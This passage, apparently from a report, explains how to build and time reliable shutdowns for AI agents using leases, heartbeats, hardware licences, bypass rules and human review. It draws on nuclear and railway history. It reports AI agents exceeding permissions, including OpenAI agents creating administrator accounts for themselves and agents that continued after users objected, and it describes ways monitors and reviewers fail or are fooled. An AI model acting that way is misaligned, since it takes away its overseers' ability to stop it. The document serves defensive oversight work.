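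Reviewers can also be overwhelmed. At a false-block rate of 0.4% and half an hour per review, 200 agents that each run 100 inspected commands a day would need 40 hours of review every day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that large fleets produce more requests than people can meaningfully review. It adds that an agent can reach the approval point through steps that each look harmless, so the reviewer also needs to see those earlier steps.

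If nobody answers, the agent should stay paused. A pause that ends automatically after ten minutes protects only against harm that someone can recognise in that time, so at night it may not protect against any. But staying paused can also be harmful, for example if the agent is routing emergency calls or has moved only half of a database. The owner of such an agent needs a backup that can take over the calls, or a way for the agent to finish or undo its current step before it pauses. The agent must be able to finish or undo the step before the harm that the pause is meant to prevent occurs.

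## De-energize-to-trip and dead-man designs

A monitor that should stop an AI agent can crash, and the connection that carries its stop command can break. If the agent runs until a command arrives, either fault leaves the monitor unable to stop it. Reactor and railway engineers deal with this by building machines that run only while they receive a signal and stop when it ends for any reason.

### Control rods that fall when the power fails

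The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a pressurised water reactor design with 89 drives that use electromagnets to hold and move the control rods. When the current stops, gravity pulls the rods into the core. The magnets' power supply doesn't have to meet the standards for safety equipment, because its failure shuts the reactor down.

Criterion 23 in Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50 makes this a general requirement for nuclear reactors. If a reactor's protection system is disconnected, loses electric power or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation, it must "fail into a safe state" or into another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable. The criterion allows the second option because losing power does not always put a machine in its safest state. Cooling pumps, for example, must keep running after a scram, so Criterion 17 requires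 both an onsite and an offsite power supply for safety equipment.

Engineers call the arrangement with the rods de-energize-to-trip. The consultancy Kenexis describes it as the usual choice in the process industries, where compressed air might hold a valve open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve. An energize-to-trip system needs power or a signal to act. The two designs respond differently to most faults:

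| Fault | De-energize-to-trip | Energize-to-trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Trips at once, usually a false trip | Keeps running and cannot trip |
| Lost power | Trips at once | Keeps running and cannot trip without a backup supply |
| Relay stuck in its running position | Cannot trip through that relay | Cannot trip through that relay |
| Dead controller | Trips, if the controller's outputs drop to zero | Keeps running and cannot trip |

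A de-energize-to-trip design does not protect against a stuck relay. At Salem, the undervoltage trips lost their current as intended but stuck, while the shunt trips, which need current to act, worked. The later US rule on failed scrams requires reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox to have a second system, of a different design, that can cut the power to the rods.

A controller can also freeze with its output still on, which keeps the machine running. Rockwell Automation's *De-Energize to Trip systems* describes a safety controller that sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault, and also sets readings from a faulty input module to zero. For one type of paired input, however, the safe value is one, so the engineer has to add logic that overrides the zero.

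### Systems that need power to act

A fire suppression system that released its water whenever a wire broke could damage equipment and injure people. Emerson, which sells such systems, adds that chemical suppression in an enclosed space can be dangerous and that staff may start ignoring alarms if too many are false. On an oil platform, one broken wire could shut down the whole platform. Engineers therefore commonly leave these circuits unpowered until there is a fire.

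A broken wire then causes no false trip, but it goes unnoticed unless the line is monitored. Monitoring typically uses a constant current too weak to release the water. The current stops if the wire breaks and rises if there is a short circuit, and either change raises an alarm. According to Control Global's *Failing safely with shutdown systems*, the US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, requires automatic monitoring so that staff can find and repair faults quickly.

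Suppose the wiring breaks once in 100 years on average. If staff discover a break only at the annual test, the circuit stays dead for an average of half a year, so it is out of action 0.5% of the time. If monitoring reveals the break immediately and the repair takes a day, that falls to about 0.003%. The monitoring covers only the wiring, so it would not detect a valve that has rusted shut.

The right design depends on the hazard. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* explains that engineers first work out what action would make the plant safe, then how to carry it out. A spring can close a valve without power, but pumping a chemical into a tank to stop a reaction usually takes power.

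Many ways of stopping an AI agent are energize-to-trip. Revoking its credentials, for example, works only if the revocation reaches every service that accepts them. Credentials that expire after ten minutes stop working without a revocation message. The 24-hour hold on the online shop's refunds could work either way. A broken monitor lets the wrong refunds through if each one goes out unless someone cancels it, but delays all of them if each one needs a confirmation.

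### The pedal at Waterfall

A dead-man design stops the system unless a person or device keeps confirming that it may run. On many trains the driver has to hold down a pedal or keep a handle twisted, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go.

On 31 January 2003, a Tangara electric train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. Soon afterwards, the driver very probably became incapacitated while the train was at full power, but the brakes did not come on. The train entered a curve at about 117 km/h, roughly 7 km/h above the speed at which it would overturn there. The driver and six passengers died.

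The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* concluded that the weight of the driver's legs had probably held the pedal down. He weighed about 118 kg, and simulator tests showed that anyone over 110 kg could hold the pedal unintentionally if both feet were forward on it. The pedals investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but then released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg. Railway Gazette reports that Commissioner Peter McInerney, who led the official inquiry, also found that the pedal had failed to apply the brakes. He attributed the driver's collapse to a cardiac arrest, which the ministry's investigators considered only a possibility.

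The railway had known about the weakness since November 1988, when an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. In March 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had since made the system safer. Drivers tested its basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on. Neither test checked whether the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal, and Salem's weekly breaker tests had a similar gap.

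Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately by wedging a signal flag between it and the desk, which held it in position without the driver's foot. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this practice in all 29 cars they sampled at random.

The guard, who was supposed to be the backup, had about 70 seconds from the application of full power until the train overturned. Nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train, and he did not apply the emergency brake.

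### Devices that ask for a response

A vigilance device requires repeated actions from the driver. It waits, then shows a warning light, sounds an alarm and applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. In modern versions, operating the controls counts as a response, and the waiting time depends on the train's speed. Only these versions could complete the cycle in less than 60 seconds.

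The inquiry commissioned a calculation, which showed that a vigilance device of the kind fitted to some other trains in the state would have braked the Waterfall train to below the overturning speed in time. But the investigators warned that on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest cycle ended, and they did not regard a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for the pedal. In its report on another accident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau also cautioned that vigilance devices may work less well on busy city lines, where drivers have more to do.

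The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same idea to cars that steer, accelerate and brake for themselves within a motorway lane. It took effect in 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. If the driver falls asleep, the car must go through these steps:

1. The car looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. At least two kinds of sign must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds.
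2. If they have not, the car gives a warning at once. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.
3. The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds.
4. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request began.
5. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, turns on its hazard lights and stays where it has stopped until someone drives it away.

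The driver has at least ten seconds to take over, and a manufacturer may allow longer. But after a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, braking at that rate takes about 9 seconds. A car that used the full time allowed in the first two steps and the minimum in the fourth would stop about 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds after the driver fell asleep. The Waterfall train ran out of control for not much longer, but the car keeps steering and braking for traffic while it waits, so a long wait is much less dangerous.

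### Heartbeats and leases for AI agents

Computers have long had similar mechanisms. A watchdog timer counts down to a restart or shutdown, and a working program keeps resetting it. A heartbeat is a short message that one program sends to another at regular intervals, and the receiver treats a missing message as a failure. A lease is a permission that expires unless a person or program renews it.

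Heartbeats from an agent to its monitor reveal when the agent has crashed, but a misbehaving agent can keep sending them. To stop such an agent, the monitor has to send the heartbeats instead, and the service that carries out the agent's commands has to refuse those commands once the heartbeats stop. OpenAI's Control Room comes close to this design, and its delay of up to 35 seconds is in effect a short lease.

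*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through private law, relays the observation that stopping an agent may also mean stopping each sub-agent it started. If the sub-agents' leases depend on the first agent's lease, all the leases expire together. The proposal also describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments. Restarting an environment issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, so any copies the agent had made would stop working too.

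### How long should a lease be?

If the monitor fails or stops renewing, the agent can continue for

time to stop = remaining lease + shutdown time

The worst case is a monitor that fails just after a renewal, when the whole lease remains.

Suppose the online shop's monitor renews the refund agents' lease every second. Once the lease has expired, the payment service needs 5 seconds to stop refunds already in progress. The twenty agents can pay out at most $4,000 a minute, and the shop can bear a loss of $20,000. The last column shows how many outages a year would outlast each lease, using assumed figures:

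| Lease | Worst-case time to stop | Most the agents can pay out | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | $1,000 | 200 |
| 1 minute | 1 min 5 s | $4,333 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 5 s | $20,333 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 1 h 0 min 5 s | $240,333 | 0.5 |

A five-minute lease is slightly too long to keep the loss within $20,000. The longest it can be is 4 minutes 55 seconds if the monitor stops renewing it as soon as the agents go wrong, or 3 minutes 55 seconds if the monitor needs a minute to detect the problem. The monitor can also send a direct stop command, which is faster when it gets through. If the command doesn't get through, the agents stop when the lease expires.

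Renewing early reduces false trips without lengthening the worst case. If the monitor renewed a one-minute lease only every 30 seconds, an outage could begin with 30 seconds left, so shorter outages would cause trips.

A second connection helps more. Suppose each connection has 30 outages a year, lasting three minutes on average. If they fail independently, both will be down together about 2 × 30 × 30 × 3 / 525,600 ≈ 0.01 times a year, or once a century. But two connections through the same cloud provider would often fail together. And if a separate monitor at the end of each connection can renew the lease, one faulty monitor can keep the agents running. Like two-out-of-two voting, this arrangement reduces false trips but increases missed ones.

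### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want to build leases into the chips that run AI. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each one controls something the chip cannot do without, such as routing data, and works as a dead-man switch:

1. The circuit's allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
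2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the circuit blocks its part of the chip when none is left.

Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal may never reach a stolen chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. He estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a current AI chip.

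*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes periodic licences as a "controllable pause button" that could let governments halt AI development after the chips are in use. These licences are still only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such ideas, calls enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and longer to replace existing ones.

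The equation for the shop's lease also applies here, with much longer times. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure leaves time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a physical storage device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which describes an earlier firmware-based design, recommends storing several licences on the chip to avoid needless interruptions. With a one-day licence in use and three more stored, a chip could run for up to four days after new licences stop arriving, instead of one. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a chip running at half speed also takes twice as long to use it up. Such delays may be acceptable for stopping a training run that takes months, but they are far too long for stopping an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

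*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence with a computation limit and an expiry date, so that a chip could not make its allowance last longer by running slowly. The chip checks the licence locally, so it can work without contacting the authority at that moment.

The authority's signing keys would be a shared point of failure. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on them would eventually stop permanently. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places to protect against loss, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key to protect against theft.

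### When renewal becomes automatic

A lease protects only if a person or system would refuse to renew it when the agent misbehaves. If an engineer has to click "continue" every ten minutes, the click can become a reflex. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts. The engineer might also write a script that clicks "continue", which would serve the same purpose as the flag under the desk.

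Programs can have the same fault. If a separate timer sends the monitor's heartbeat, the heartbeat can continue after the part that inspects commands has frozen. The monitor should send each renewal only after it completes a new inspection of the agent's recent commands. For a person, the prompt could include a question that requires looking at the agent's work, such as which database the agent is changing. Answering one every ten minutes would be tiresome, so this suits long leases better than short ones.

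An agent must also be unable to renew its own lease. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, and an agent with that much access could probably have issued renewals too. The renewal key should therefore be kept on a system the agent cannot reach, even with administrator rights on its own machine.

OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause a test unless they can show that an alert is false. This makes stopping the default in human decisions too, but staff can also start declaring alerts false out of habit.

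### When stopping does harm

Cutting the signal is safe only if the system has a safe state to enter. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's point that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause significant economic loss. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic a response to many threats and disrupts other work on the same system.

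An expired lease can trigger a limit milder than full shutdown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) both allow a chip without a valid licence to run at reduced capacity. This preserves some service, but it guards only against harms that depend on speed or scale.

For many agents, it would be better to let individual permissions expire. If the shop loses contact with its monitor, its agents could lose the right to issue refunds but continue to answer questions. The owner would have to decide in advance whether each permission should expire, much as the EPR's designers use different criteria for the safe state of each protective function.

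Suppose an AI system controls a town's water pumps, and the reservoir holds six hours' supply. If an expired lease stopped the pumps, the town would run out of water unless someone restarted them within six hours. Leaving the pumps at their last setting could be worse, because that setting may have been the AI's mistake. Instead, a simple controller could take over, switching the pumps on at one water level and off at another. It might use more electricity, but it would give staff time to find out what had happened.

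Some services have no such fallback. The owner may decide that the AI should keep running when contact is lost and stop only on command, which is an energize-to-trip design. The stop channel then needs constant monitoring, like the wiring of a fire suppression system. The owner could send a harmless test message through it every minute and alert staff whenever one fails to arrive. Until staff repair the channel, nothing can stop the AI remotely, so someone has to be close enough to disconnect it by hand.

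## What stays with people once the trip is automatic

With an automatic trip, people are still responsible for stopping the system in situations no sensor covers, overriding or bypassing the trip when they think it is wrong, changing its thresholds, and deciding when the system may run again.

### Stopping a system when no alarm has gone off

A sensor detects only the dangers its designer thought of. The online shop's monitor adds up refunds. If an agent starts sending customers each other's addresses, the refund total stays normal, and the shop depends on an employee to read a complaint and stop the agent.

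That employee may be too late or unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found 60 in which the chance to intervene had passed before anyone could use it. In 42, someone recognised the problem but failed to regain control. In 25 of those, the agent carried on or went further even though the user objected. An objection typed into a chat works only if the agent complies, so a manual trip has to work without the agent's cooperation.

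People also hesitate when they have time, because the losses from stopping are certain and immediate, while the harm from continuing is only possible. Someone who stops a system has to explain the lost work and may have no evidence that the stop prevented an accident. OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

Experience may make people wait longer before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot navigate walls and dead ends. Novices mostly stepped in on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave it more time, and one thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself. This patience is reasonable with a slow robot, but it could be harmful with an agent that can delete a database.

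Procedures can remove much of the judgement from the decision. Salem's revised instruction gave its operators a criterion they could check in seconds. The shop's criterion could be to stop the agents whenever a customer receives someone else's data. The employee on shift needs the authority to stop them without calling a manager, who may be asleep. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a false trip made in good faith, and keep that promise even when the trip costs it money.

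### Overriding a correct automatic action

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. Two minutes into the accident, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the flow.

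The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. The level was rising, so they feared the whole system was filling with water. But the pressure was falling, which pointed to a leak. A light on the panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the leak continued for over two hours.

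Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant had wrongly interfered with the same kind of pumps while a relief valve was stuck open. Their reactor was at only 9% power and suffered no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the fuel might well have been damaged. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the lesson on to other plants.

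The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a less clear example. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that operators had disabled automatic shutdown systems for a test and lists overridden safety systems among the root causes. The official view of the operators' role later changed. The international advisory group that first reported after a meeting in Vienna (IAEA, *Post-Accident Review Meeting*, 1986) acknowledged in a later report, INSAG-7, that most of the accusations of rule-breaking were mistaken or less relevant. INSAG-7 also reflected a Soviet commission's view that switching off the emergency cooling and interfering with protection settings had not contributed to the original cause.

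The shutdown system itself was dangerous because inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power if too few were already in the core. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but calculations after the accident put the figure at eight shortly before the test. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* states that the design gave operators no instrument for measuring this margin and no automatic protection if it fell too low.

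At Chernobyl, someone pressed the scram button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later there were signals of a runaway power increase. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports disagreement over whether the rods started the surge or boiling water already had. An automatic trip would have inserted the same rods, so leaving the protections on would have helped only if they had tripped the reactor early enough. Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence against bypassing protections than Three Mile Island is against overriding them. It does show that when an automatic system lacks a sensor, people can't make up for it if they can't see the reading either.

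### Rules for a bypass

Some bypasses are necessary. A technician may need to repair a sensor, or an agent may have a legitimate reason to delete thousands of old records. These rules limit the risk:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The bypass expires automatically | Someone forgets to remove it |
| A second person checks a different reading and approves it | The first person has misread the situation |
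| The main screen shows it for as long as it lasts | The next shift assumes the protection is on |
| A log records who used it, why, and what happened | Nobody learns from an override that happened to do no harm |

The time limit matters because one forgotten bypass can disable a cutoff for longer than all the others combined. Suppose staff bypass a cutoff twelve times a year for two hours each. The cutoff is then off for 24 hours, or 0.3% of the year. If they forget one bypass for 45 days, that rises to nearly 13%. If each bypass expired automatically after four hours, the total could not exceed 0.6%.

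A second person helps little if both look at the same misleading instrument. At Three Mile Island, even supervisors took a long time to recognise the damage. A rule requiring someone to check the pressure before cutting the flow would have revealed that the pressure and water level readings conflicted.

Many users of AI agents have bypasses that never expire. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, such as ones allowing any Python program to run. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again once the user leaves that mode.

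Auto mode is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Running it by hand is safer because it bypasses the check for only one command, while leaving auto mode removes the check for everything that follows.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically. Those figures don't give the risk of automatic approval, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

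### Changing a threshold

After a few false trips, someone will want to raise the threshold. If a manager raises the shop's setpoint from $15,000 to $18,000 without making the shutdown faster, the delay and the counting error could still add $5,000, bringing the total to $23,000. That is $3,000 over the limit, and nobody would notice the problem until a real emergency.

Whoever raises a threshold should repeat the original calculation and replay past incidents against the new value. Someone who isn't affected by the false trips should approve the change, and nobody should make it during an incident.

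Software can also loosen limits by learning from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A system that treats those approvals as a sign of trust would request approval less often because the user had stopped paying attention.

### What happens to people who supervise automation

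In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that overseeing them wears down the skills needed to do it. It recommends rotating human supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

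Driving experiments have produced mixed results on whether long periods of automation make people worse at taking back control. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019) had 30 people watch a film while a simulated car drove itself. People reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after an hour than after ten minutes. But *Getting back in the loop* tested 52 people after 5 to 60 minutes of automation and found no steady decline. Performance also changed markedly on the second drive as people adapted.

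Sleepiness may be a bigger problem when people have nothing to do but watch. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, found signs of sleepiness in 80% of participants during a 50-minute automated drive with no other task. Almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

Studies of AI agents test whether people notice the agents' mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

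The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More skilled programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

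In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, a second saw only the actions that an AI model referred to it, and a third set its own rules in advance.

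| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 60% | 18 |
| AI model passes on doubtful actions | 54% | 10 |
| Person sets rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In the third group, 81% of the rules were "ask", which postponed the decision, and participants then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

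People who decided every action in Yan's study blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. One likely reason is that seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. Real dangers are rare, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to everyday approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people see which prompts need attention.

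### The review before restart

Salem's operators stopped the reactor about half a minute after its automatic trip failed on 25 February 1983. A month later, Dircks was still reporting to the NRC's commissioners on 16 issues, including the breakers, operator training and purchasing procedures. The reactor was in a safe state, so the delay cost the owner money but did not increase the danger from the fault.

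The NRC's *Generic Letter 83-28* required plants to explain a shutdown before restarting and to be able to record and recall the data needed to diagnose it. At Three Mile Island, much of the data survived only because a temporary recorder from the plant's start-up was still in place. In some cases the owner also needs the NRC's approval to restart. A panel reviews the repairs, and then a senior regional official decides.

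An unexplained signal should delay a restart even if it looks like a false alarm. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that operators had sometimes seen warnings of excessive power after earlier trips and dismissed them as spurious because they could not explain them. He believed the shutdown system had caused real power surges. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the design, but the plant's own account of the shutdown system supports him.

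For an AI agent, a reviewer would need to answer four questions:

1. What set off the trip, and was the danger real?
2. Did the automatic stop work, or did a person act first?
3. Which jobs, credentials and half-finished changes did the agent leave behind?
4. What has changed that will prevent a repeat?

Staff should copy the logs before repairing anything, because repairs can erase records. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server in July 2026, the rebuild also erased the agents' message board. The person who approves the restart should not be under pressure to finish the agent's task, and could first restart one agent with a low spending cap. These steps are needed after a shutdown of all the agents, but not after a single blocked command.

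### Should a person decide before the shutdown?

There are good reasons to want a person to decide before a system shuts down. A person can be held responsible for a costly shutdown. They may know something missing from the monitor's data, such as that today's surge in refunds comes from a product recall. They may also recognise that an attacker has faked an alarm to cause an outage.

These advantages are worth having only if the decision comes in time. The times people need differ enormously:

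| Situation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A driver takes over after a request | 2.7 seconds on average, and almost 20 in the slowest study |
| A person already watching an agent answers a prompt | About 8 seconds on average |
| A reactor crew first responds to an ambiguous leak | Over 5 minutes for the slowest crews |
| OpenAI's staff check a severe alert | Up to 30 minutes |

The driving times come from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of published experiments. The 8 seconds is the average time to answer in Yan's first group. Its members still approved 40% of the unrequested actions, so people may answer quickly without considering the action carefully.

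The shop could let a person decide first under the refund limit that leaves 45 minutes, but 27 seconds is too short for that. An automatic pause, followed by a human decision on whether to continue, keeps most of the advantages of human judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The record shows who was responsible for letting the agent continue, and the shop's managers remain responsible for the threshold they chose.

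A pause still lets an attacker interrupt the service with a false alarm, but a person can end the interruption once they realise the alarm is false. If a person had to approve every shutdown, an attacker who wanted the agent to keep running would only have to persuade the reviewer that nothing was wrong. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

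## Carrying out the stop and testing how long it takes

An AI agent has stopped when nothing it started can have any further effect and nothing can start it again. Ending the agent's process achieves only part of this. A job the agent scheduled on Monday can still run on Tuesday, and a payment service may still be processing refunds it has already accepted.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Organisations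 also need a quick way to restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the model.

### What has to be cut

| What to cut | How it can outlast the agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | Software that restarts crashed programs brings it back | No new process appears in the next few minutes |
| Queued and scheduled actions | A queue or timer runs them without the agent | The queue is empty and no timers remain |
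| Copies and sub-agents | They run on other machines or under other names | Compare what is running with a launch record the agent cannot edit |
| Credentials | Each key or login may need its own revocation | A test request with each one fails |
| Network routes | A connection that is already open may survive a new blocking rule | Old connections have closed and new ones fail |
| Instructions already sent | Another service carries them out | That service confirms the cancellation |

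It is usually better to block restarts first, then cut the network and credentials, and then end the processes. If staff end the main process first, it may restart within seconds, and its sub-agents keep working in the meantime. Staff also need a separate connection to the machines, or cutting the network will lock them out too.

Credentials can be hard to find. The NCSC's list includes API keys (which programs use to identify themselves), SSH keys (for logging in to remote machines), permissions to use other accounts, and sessions that are already logged in. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity. It also suggests using a proxy, a program between the agent and outside services, to add the credential to each request. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot copy it, and closing the proxy cuts off everything that depends on it.

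Staff may not be able to recall an instruction once an agent has sent it to another company. The NCSC advises making an agent's activity easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A company that receives strange requests at night then knows whom to call. Someone has to answer, because that call may be the first sign of trouble. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes an executive at Checkmarx, a security company, who argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting".

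### The work that begins with a trip

After a scram, a reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat from the radioactive decay of fission products. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, between 1% and 1.5% an hour later, and about 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. The control rods cannot reduce decay heat, so the cooling has to continue. At Three Mile Island, the scram worked, but the core was damaged afterwards because it wasn't cooled enough.

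A stopped AI agent also leaves work unfinished. Unlike a reactor's decay heat, which falls by itself, a half-moved database gets worse over time if new orders go into one half while staff read the other.

The people doing the repairs need access that the trip does not remove. If the online shop stops its refund agents by closing its whole account with the payment service, its staff can't cancel the wrongful refunds either. The shop therefore needs to know both how long it takes until the agents can do nothing more and how long it takes until the records and payments are in order.

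### An 86-second stop

Suppose the shop's monitor takes 5 seconds to detect a problem and 1 second to decide on a shutdown. Revoking the agents' access takes another 20 seconds. The agents also hold access tokens, which are temporary passes. Many services accept a token until it expires, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. Revocation prevents new tokens but leaves the old ones working for up to 60 seconds. The total is

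5 + 1 + 20 + 60 = 86 seconds.

At the $4,000 a minute that the agents can pay out with refunds capped at $20, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Time to stop | Most the agents can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes 10 minutes to decide | 685 seconds | $45,667 |
| The monitor decides in 1 second | 86 seconds | $5,733 |
| The monitor decides instantly | 85 seconds | $5,667 |
| The monitor decides in 1 second and tokens last 10 seconds | 36 seconds | $2,400 |
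| The monitor decides in 1 second and a proxy holds the credentials | 26 seconds | $1,733 |

Automating the decision saves ten minutes, which leaves a total of about 86 seconds. A faster monitor barely reduces that total, and only shorter tokens or the proxy can bring it down much further. The last row assumes that the proxy checks every request and that the agents have no other route to the payment service.

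In the shop's setpoint calculation, the highest safe setpoint is about $13,300 if the stop takes 86 seconds and $16,600 if it takes 36 seconds. But shorter tokens, like shorter leases, cause more false trips.

The 86 seconds is the worst case, in which an agent renewed its token just before the revocation took effect. If a single agent renews its token only when the old one runs out, the token has 30 seconds left on average, and the stop takes 56 seconds. With twenty agents renewing at unrelated times, the shop has to wait for the last token to expire. On average that token has

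60 × 20 / 21 ≈ 57 seconds

left, which brings the average stop to 83 seconds. A test with one agent would therefore make the shutdown look nearly half a minute faster than it is for all twenty.

### How nuclear plants time a trip

A reactor's safety analysis assumes a maximum time for each trip, and the plant has to show that its equipment is fast enough. The US standard specifications for Westinghouse plants define this response time as the interval from when a reading passes the setpoint at the sensor until the coils holding the control rods lose voltage (quoted in *Revise Response Time Testing Definition*, 2017, by the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force). Plants time the fall of the rods separately, starting from that loss of voltage.

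Timing for emergency pumps and valves continues until the equipment can do its job. A pump must have reached the required pressure, and the time includes starting a diesel generator if the pump needs one. An AI team that stopped timing when the credential service replied "request received" would be making the same kind of mistake as timing only the pump's start signal.

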